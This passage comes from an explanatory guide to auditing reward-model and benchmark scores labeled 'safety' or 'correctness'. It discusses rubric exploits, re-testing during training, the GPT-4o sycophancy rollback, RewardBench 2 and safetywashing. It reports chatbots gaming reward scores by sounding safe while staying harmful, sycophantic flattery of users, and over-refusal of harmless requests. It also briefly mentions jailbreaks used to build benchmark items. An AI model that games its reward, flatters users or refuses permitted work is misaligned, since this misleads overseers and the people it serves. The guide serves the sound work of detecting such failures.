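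- **Resistance to exploits.** One model wrote responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scored them, and another model, which couldn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring response was a real exploit. The exploit rate is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 out of 10 and that this verifier confirmed.

The exploits generally looked like good responses but lacked the substance. For instance, a response might appear to support its claims without really doing so.

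| Source of the rubric | Structure, out of 5 | Agreement between judges (α) | Human choices predicted | Exploit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
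| PReMISE, revised against exploits | 4.39 | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

No source was best on everything. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement between judges but also the highest exploit rate, so judges can agree on a score that is easy to exploit. Auto-Rubric had the lowest exploit rate, but in one dataset only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt. Roy and colleagues suggest that criteria that rarely apply give an attacker little to exploit, while specific, widely applicable criteria are easier to exploit. If so, a low exploit rate is reassuring only when the rubric also covers the responses that matter.

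The researchers had a language model revise their own rubric, giving it examples of each criterion's failures and a fixed list of permitted changes. The model could, for instance, state when a criterion applies, name something that shouldn't earn credit, or cap the score when an essential element is missing. The researchers accepted a change only if it lowered the exploit rate on separate test data without reducing reliability there. The exploit rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the reliability requirement, the exploit rate fell further, to 29.9%, but agreement fell to 0.488.

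They also tried keeping only criteria that usually favored the response people preferred. The rubric then predicted 68.6% of human choices, up from 65.0%, but this did little to make it harder to fool, as the exploit rate fell only to 43.2%.

The revision is an improvement if the verifier's decisions are right. Three people checked 42 high-scoring responses. Of the 22 that the verifier had labeled exploits, a majority agreed that 16 were exploits, and the verifier missed three others. The accuracy is reasonable, but the sample is too small to show whether the verifier made the same mistakes before and after the revision. The revised rubrics also averaged 18 criteria instead of 20, so the two rates don't cover exactly the same criteria.

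Even after the revision, more than a third of the attempts succeeded. Roy and colleagues treat the exploit rate as a lower limit, because a stronger attacker could find more exploits. Training a chatbot against the score could also exploit it more than these attempts did, since the chatbot would adapt to the score over hundreds of steps. They left training with these rubrics to future work, so we don't know whether the revised rubric would produce a better chatbot.

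### Labeled heads can help even if their labels are unproven

Splitting a reward into labeled scores can also make it harder to exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a reward model with one head for overall preference and others for the HelpSteer2 ratings, such as correctness and verbosity. Unlike ArmoRM's developers, they let both kinds of training change the shared network. They then optimized a chatbot on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data.

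With ordinary reward models, the chatbot's gold score often stalled or fell as optimization continued. The joint model did significantly better than every alternative tested, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of up to 405 responses. The overall head worked about as well alone as when averaged with the labeled heads, which suggests that the extra ratings helped mainly by improving the shared representation. A developer could use the extra ratings in training without showing anyone a "correctness" score.

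The benefit isn't evidence that the labels are accurate. People's ratings of correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 were nearly interchangeable, but the network could still have learned something useful about quality from them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average across the labeled scores. But one of those scores can be low even when the average is high, and the proof concerns the scores rather than the properties they are named after.

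Joint training may make the labels less distinct, because the network that produces the "correctness" score is also trained to predict overall preference. An auditor should repeat the overlap tests on the joint model.

How the developer adds the ratings also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on them and averaged its scores with an ordinary reward model's, the average did worse than the ordinary model alone at picking the best response. They attribute this to the separate model being weak, as it had little training data. The main comparison used a small chatbot and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, so people might not see the same benefit.

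### A re-test schedule

A re-test needs fresh responses from the trained model, blind human ratings of the property the score is named for, and a measure the developer keeps out of training. The automatic checks take little effort, so the developer can run them often and collect human ratings only at a few important points.

1. **Before training.** Set aside prompts that training will never use. Collect the original model's responses, score them, and have people rate them. Edit some of them to find out which cheap changes raise the score.
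2. **Every 20 to 25 steps.** Generate new responses to the reserved prompts. Compare the training score with the outside measure, which could be a set of expert criteria or a judge from another model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge, and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects.
3. **When the two measures diverge, and at the end.** Mix responses from the original and trained models in random order, and ask people to rate only the named property, using the written definition. They shouldn't see the scores or know which model wrote what. Use different raters for each property.
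4. **After the final ratings.** Read a sample of responses for habits the original model didn't have, such as a new stock phrase. Add and remove each habit to see whether it changes the score.
5. **After any change to the reward, the rubric or the kind of prompt.** Start again with a new baseline.

Here is an invented result for a "safety" score, with 200 reserved prompts and human ratings from 1 to 5.

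| | Original model | Step 50 | Step 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average "safety" score | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Average human safety rating | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Expert criteria met | 54% | 55% | 43% |
| Correlation between score and human rating | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the change in rating from the original model has a standard deviation of 1.5 across the 200 prompts, the average change has a standard error of 1.5/√200 = 0.11. The rise of 0.1 at step 50 could easily be chance, but the fall of 0.3 at step 300 probably isn't. By step 300, the score is rising while safety falls, and the score hardly distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones. The developer could go back to the model from step 50, but that model's higher score wouldn't be good evidence that it is safer than the original.

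If the trained chatbot learns to sound careful, raters without medical training might also mistake a dangerous answer for a safe one. At least some of the raters for the warfarin question should be pharmacists.

The outside measure loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions, because this favors versions that happen to score well on it. A developer who does this should save a second set of prompts and ratings for the final test.

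Mahmoud and colleagues suggest another check, which needs no outside judge. The developer has the chatbot write responses while it can see the rubric, then calculates how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In their experiments, this likelihood closely tracked the outside judges' scores and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked. The check could help a developer decide when to stop and collect human ratings. But it measures how well the chatbot has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

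If the score fails, the developer can collect ratings of the new responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that the benefit of doing this in k rounds grows with log k, so going from two rounds to four helps about as much as going from one to two. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as easy to exploit as the last. Each new model also needs its own tests, because evidence that the old "safety" score measured safety doesn't show that the new one does.

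## Decide what the score can support, and avoid false reassurance

A score with an unproven label can do more damage than no score, because people stop looking for problems they think it would catch. In an invented example, a company uses a "safety" score to flag harmful responses. The score catches 90% of bluntly worded harmful responses and 20% of politely worded ones, and never flags a harmless response. The company then trains its chatbot against the score. Harmful responses stay at 50 per 1,000, but the polite share of them rises from 20% to 90%. Flags therefore fall from 38 to about 14 per 1,000, and the company could wrongly conclude that its chatbot has become safer.

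| Per 1,000 responses | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Blunt and harmful (flagged) | 40 (36) | 5 (4.5) |
| Polite and harmful (flagged) | 10 (2) | 45 (9) |
| Total flagged | 38 | 13.5 |
| Total missed | 12 | 36.5 |

The number of flagged responses falls by nearly two-thirds, to about 14, but the chatbot is just as harmful as before. If the company blocks flagged responses, three times as many harmful ones now reach users.

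To find the harmful responses that the score misses, people have to read responses it did not flag. In a random sample of 600 of these, they would find about 7 harmful ones before training and 22 after. Knowing how accurate the score was before training isn't enough. It flagged 38 of 50 harmful responses then, or 76%, and dividing 13.5 by 0.76 gives an estimate of 18 harmful responses now, which is still far below 50.

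### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Good test results can also reassure a company about a property it never measured. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

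OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, and none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

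The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This assessment was early and came without published figures or an experiment to separate the effects of the changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The case therefore isn't evidence that any reward score was mislabeled, and the thumbs-up reward may have accurately measured what users liked in the moment. The mistake was treating good results on other properties as a reason not to worry about sycophancy.

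OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. After the withdrawal, it committed to blocking launches over such problems, even if the only evidence is an imperfect measure or a tester's judgment.

### A strong composite score doesn't validate its parts

ArmoRM's 92.2% in RewardBench's Safety category is weak evidence for its "safety" score, because that result is for the composite score and Wang and colleagues report no separate test of the safety head. Their comparison includes a reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, none of which concern safety, and it got 92.8%. A reward model can therefore do very well in the category without a safety head. That model is much larger than ArmoRM, though, so the comparison doesn't show that a safety head is useless.

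*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) notes that the safety pairs in *RewardBench* (2024) include both prompts that a chatbot should refuse and prompts that it should answer. A reward model that always favors refusals will therefore get many pairs wrong. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots.

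### What "Safety" and "Factuality" mean in RewardBench 2

The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Researchers still use it to test judges, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

The Safety category has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines the request, at least in part, and three that comply. For example, the correct response to a request for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun is a refusal. The researchers checked every item by hand and left out the kinds of requests where people disagree about what a chatbot should do. But because the correct response always declines, a score that detected only refusals could get close to 100%. An auditor therefore still has to add prompts that should be answered.

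Most recent chatbots correctly declined these requests, so the researchers also used weaker and intentionally unsafe models, and used simple jailbreaks to get others to comply. Some wrong responses may therefore be worse written as well as less safe, which could be another way to identify them.

GPT-4o first labeled responses to the 475 Factuality prompts as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four responses, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They spot-checked the results but describe no search for outside evidence. A high Factuality score therefore means that a reward model agrees with two language models on cases clear enough for both to give the same answer. If both models make the same factual error, the benchmark counts it as correct.

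More than half of the Factuality items contain errors that the researchers prompted a model to insert. Reward models detected these more easily than natural mistakes, so a developer who mainly worries about natural mistakes should calculate accuracy separately on the items that contain them.

There is good evidence that the two categories measure different things. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five small language models, using two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. For all five, the best reward model trained on Skywork scored higher on Safety and lower on Factuality than the best one trained on Tulu. For one of the five, Safety was 81.1% with Tulu and 88.0% with Skywork, while Factuality was 74.3% with Tulu and 62.9% with Skywork.

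These results all come from overall scores, so they don't validate any labeled head. An auditor could easily adapt the benchmark by using each head's score alone to pick responses. If the labels are accurate, ArmoRM's "safety" head should do better than its "truthfulness" head on the Safety items and worse on the Factuality items. If one head does better on both, or they do equally well on both, their names are suspect. The benchmark takes about eight minutes on an average reward model of ArmoRM's size.

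### When "safety" rises with general ability

A company can also mistake a more capable chatbot for a safer one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks, where a higher result always meant a safer model.

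| Benchmark | Intended property | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Lack of bias | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Lack of bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

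Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. BBQ's two kinds of question gave opposite results, so an auditor needs to check each part of a benchmark. Ren and colleagues criticize developers, including Google DeepMind, for presenting results on the first kind as safety results.

A benchmark's label can be accurate even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. But a developer can't then take a higher score as evidence that its safety work succeeded. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. Their study compares whole chatbots on benchmarks, so it can't show what makes a reward model's "safety" head score one response above another.

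Later studies support the concern but complicate it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. But benchmarks that shared a safety label often had correlations near or below zero with each other, so they must measure more than general ability. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations as proof of bad benchmarks, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

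They also found that the scoring method mattered more than the label. When they split benchmarks by whether a language model graded them, two benchmarks in the same group tended to rank models similarly, while sharing a label made no difference. When they split the benchmarks into three scoring methods instead, the label did matter, but only about half as much as the method. So a developer whose chatbot improves on three "safety" benchmarks graded by language models may have much less than three independent pieces of evidence.

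The formula used to calculate a score can determine whether it tracks ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examined R-Judge, the benchmark on which answering "unsafe" every time beats five real models. It found that the main score correlated 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that models correctly called safe correlated only 0.16.

Low ability can also look like safety. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, without accounting for refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models compared, had the best safety score, 0.89. It may have refused more often than the others, but an agent that tries to do harm and fails would get the same credit as one that refuses.

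Small comparisons of this kind are unreliable. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores appeared to fall as models got better at recognizing safe records, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

### What it costs to audit a score, and to drop one

Most audits will find something wrong, but discarding every imperfect score would also be a mistake. The company in the invented example would lose a tool that found 38 of 50 harmful responses before training. After training, the tool still finds about 14 harmful responses that people might otherwise miss.

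A mediocre reward model can also train a good chatbot. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models and measured each version's average result on nine tasks. These are five of the 17.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Chatbot's result after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | | 54.1 |
| Very poor | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| Poor | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| Mediocre | 55.6 | 60.7 |
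| Good | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| Best score, but built from a different model than the chatbot | 72.9 | 54.5 |

A developer who rejected every reward model scoring below 60 on the benchmark would have discarded the one that produced the best chatbot. Choosing the highest scorer would have improved the chatbot very little. Malik and colleagues conclude that a decent benchmark score is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient. However, the experiment concerned overall preference, so relying on a mediocre "safety" score could do more harm than these results suggest.

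A developer loses far less by renaming a score than by dropping it. If a "correctness" score improves training but nobody can show that it measures correctness, the developer can keep it and call it "quality rating B".

The cost of an audit depends mostly on people's time. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics chips, but they released their data, so someone with a new benchmark can run it on a few of the same models and compare the results. Human ratings are harder to avoid. If three people rate responses to 200 prompts at three stages of training, they produce 1,800 ratings, which take 90 hours at three minutes each. This is a small expense for a company with millions of users, but probably too much for a student who wants to sort a dataset.

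The effort put into checking a score should therefore depend on the harm a wrong score could cause. A day of testing edits may be enough for a score used to sort a dataset. Before a company uses a score to decide whether a medical chatbot is ready for release, it should pay for the full audit, including ratings by clinicians.

### Match the claim to the evidence

| Evidence found | Decision | Claim allowed |
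| --- | --- | --- |
| The score consistently follows a different property, such as refusal | Rename it | "This score measures refusal" |
| It works on some content, such as violence, but fails or is untested on other content, such as medical advice | Narrow the label | "This score measures harmful help with violence" |
| It finds bad responses more often than chance but misses many, or nobody has checked it on the current chatbot | Diagnose only | "These responses need a closer look" |
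| It changes with the named property, ignores irrelevant edits and ranks answers to the same prompt correctly, and the developer has an outside measure to watch during training | Use it in training | "We trained the chatbot to raise this score" |
| It also has a known and acceptable miss rate on the final chatbot's responses, based on blind ratings by qualified people | Use it as a release gate | "The chatbot met this standard on these kinds of prompt" |

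More than one row can apply. For example, a score renamed "refusal" could still be useful in training. If a score fits none of the rows, the developer should drop it.

The claim for training is deliberately modest, because the score needs a re-test before its rise can count as evidence of safety.

A score can justify delaying a release even if it isn't good enough to justify approving one. In the invented example, everything the score flagged was harmful, so a rise from 38 flags to 80 would have been a sound reason to delay, though the fall to 14 was not a sound reason to go ahead. OpenAI's commitment to block launches on imperfect measures makes sense for the same reason.

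Approval requires people to read responses, including those with passing scores. If qualified reviewers find nothing harmful in a random sample of 300 responses, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful responses is below 1% (3/300). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to review about 3,000 responses and find none harmful. Both figures assume that the reviewers recognize harmful responses, and apply only to the kinds of prompts in the sample.

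The gate should also count the most serious failures separately, because one response that recommends a lethal dose matters more than ten that insult the user. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the thresholds between levels.

### A one-page report

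The auditor should write down the decision and the reasons for it, so that someone who sees the score later knows its limits. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for documenting a language-model judge, covering the purpose of the evaluation, the criteria, the technical setup, early testing and the final results. The questions are thorough, and several are easy to forget, such as what the criteria miss and how the developer decided to stop refining the judge. But Chehbouni and colleagues report no trial of the cards, so it isn't clear whether filling them in leads to better decisions.

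Few executives will read 45 answers before approving a release, so this shorter version adapts some of the questions and adds others for trained reward models, such as where the ratings came from. The entries continue the invented example.

| Question | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What does the score measure? | Practical help toward injuring someone, in bluntly worded responses. Old name: "safety". New name: "blunt harmful help". |
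| Which versions did the audit cover? | Reward model 3, with the chatbot before and after its June training |
| What will people use it for? | Choosing responses for human review |
| Where did its ratings come from? | Crowdworkers, one per response. Few of the harmful responses they saw were polite. |
| How consistent is it? | Scores for paraphrases of the same response correlate at 0.90 |
| What supports the name? | It catches 90% of blunt harmful responses, and adding an apology or extra length doesn't change its verdicts |
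| What does it miss? | 80% of polite harmful responses. Nobody has tested it on long conversations. |
| What happened after training? | Flags fell from 38 to 14 per 1,000 responses, but harmful responses stayed at 50 |
| What harm could a wrong reading cause? | The company could release a dangerous chatbot because the number of flags fell |
| What is the alternative? | Reviewers read 600 random unflagged responses after each update |
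| What did the audit cost? | 90 hours of reviewers' time |
| What is the decision? | Diagnose only. Do not use in training or to approve a release. |
| When does this report expire? | At the next change to the chatbot, the reward model or the kinds of prompt |

If a judge model produced the score, the report should also give the model's exact version and the full prompt, because a provider can change or withdraw a model without notice.

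Developers may be tempted to leave out the entry on what the score misses. Only 34% of the 210 benchmarks in the review came with a description of their blind spots. A company that publishes its score should print that entry next to it, since most people who see the score will never open the report.
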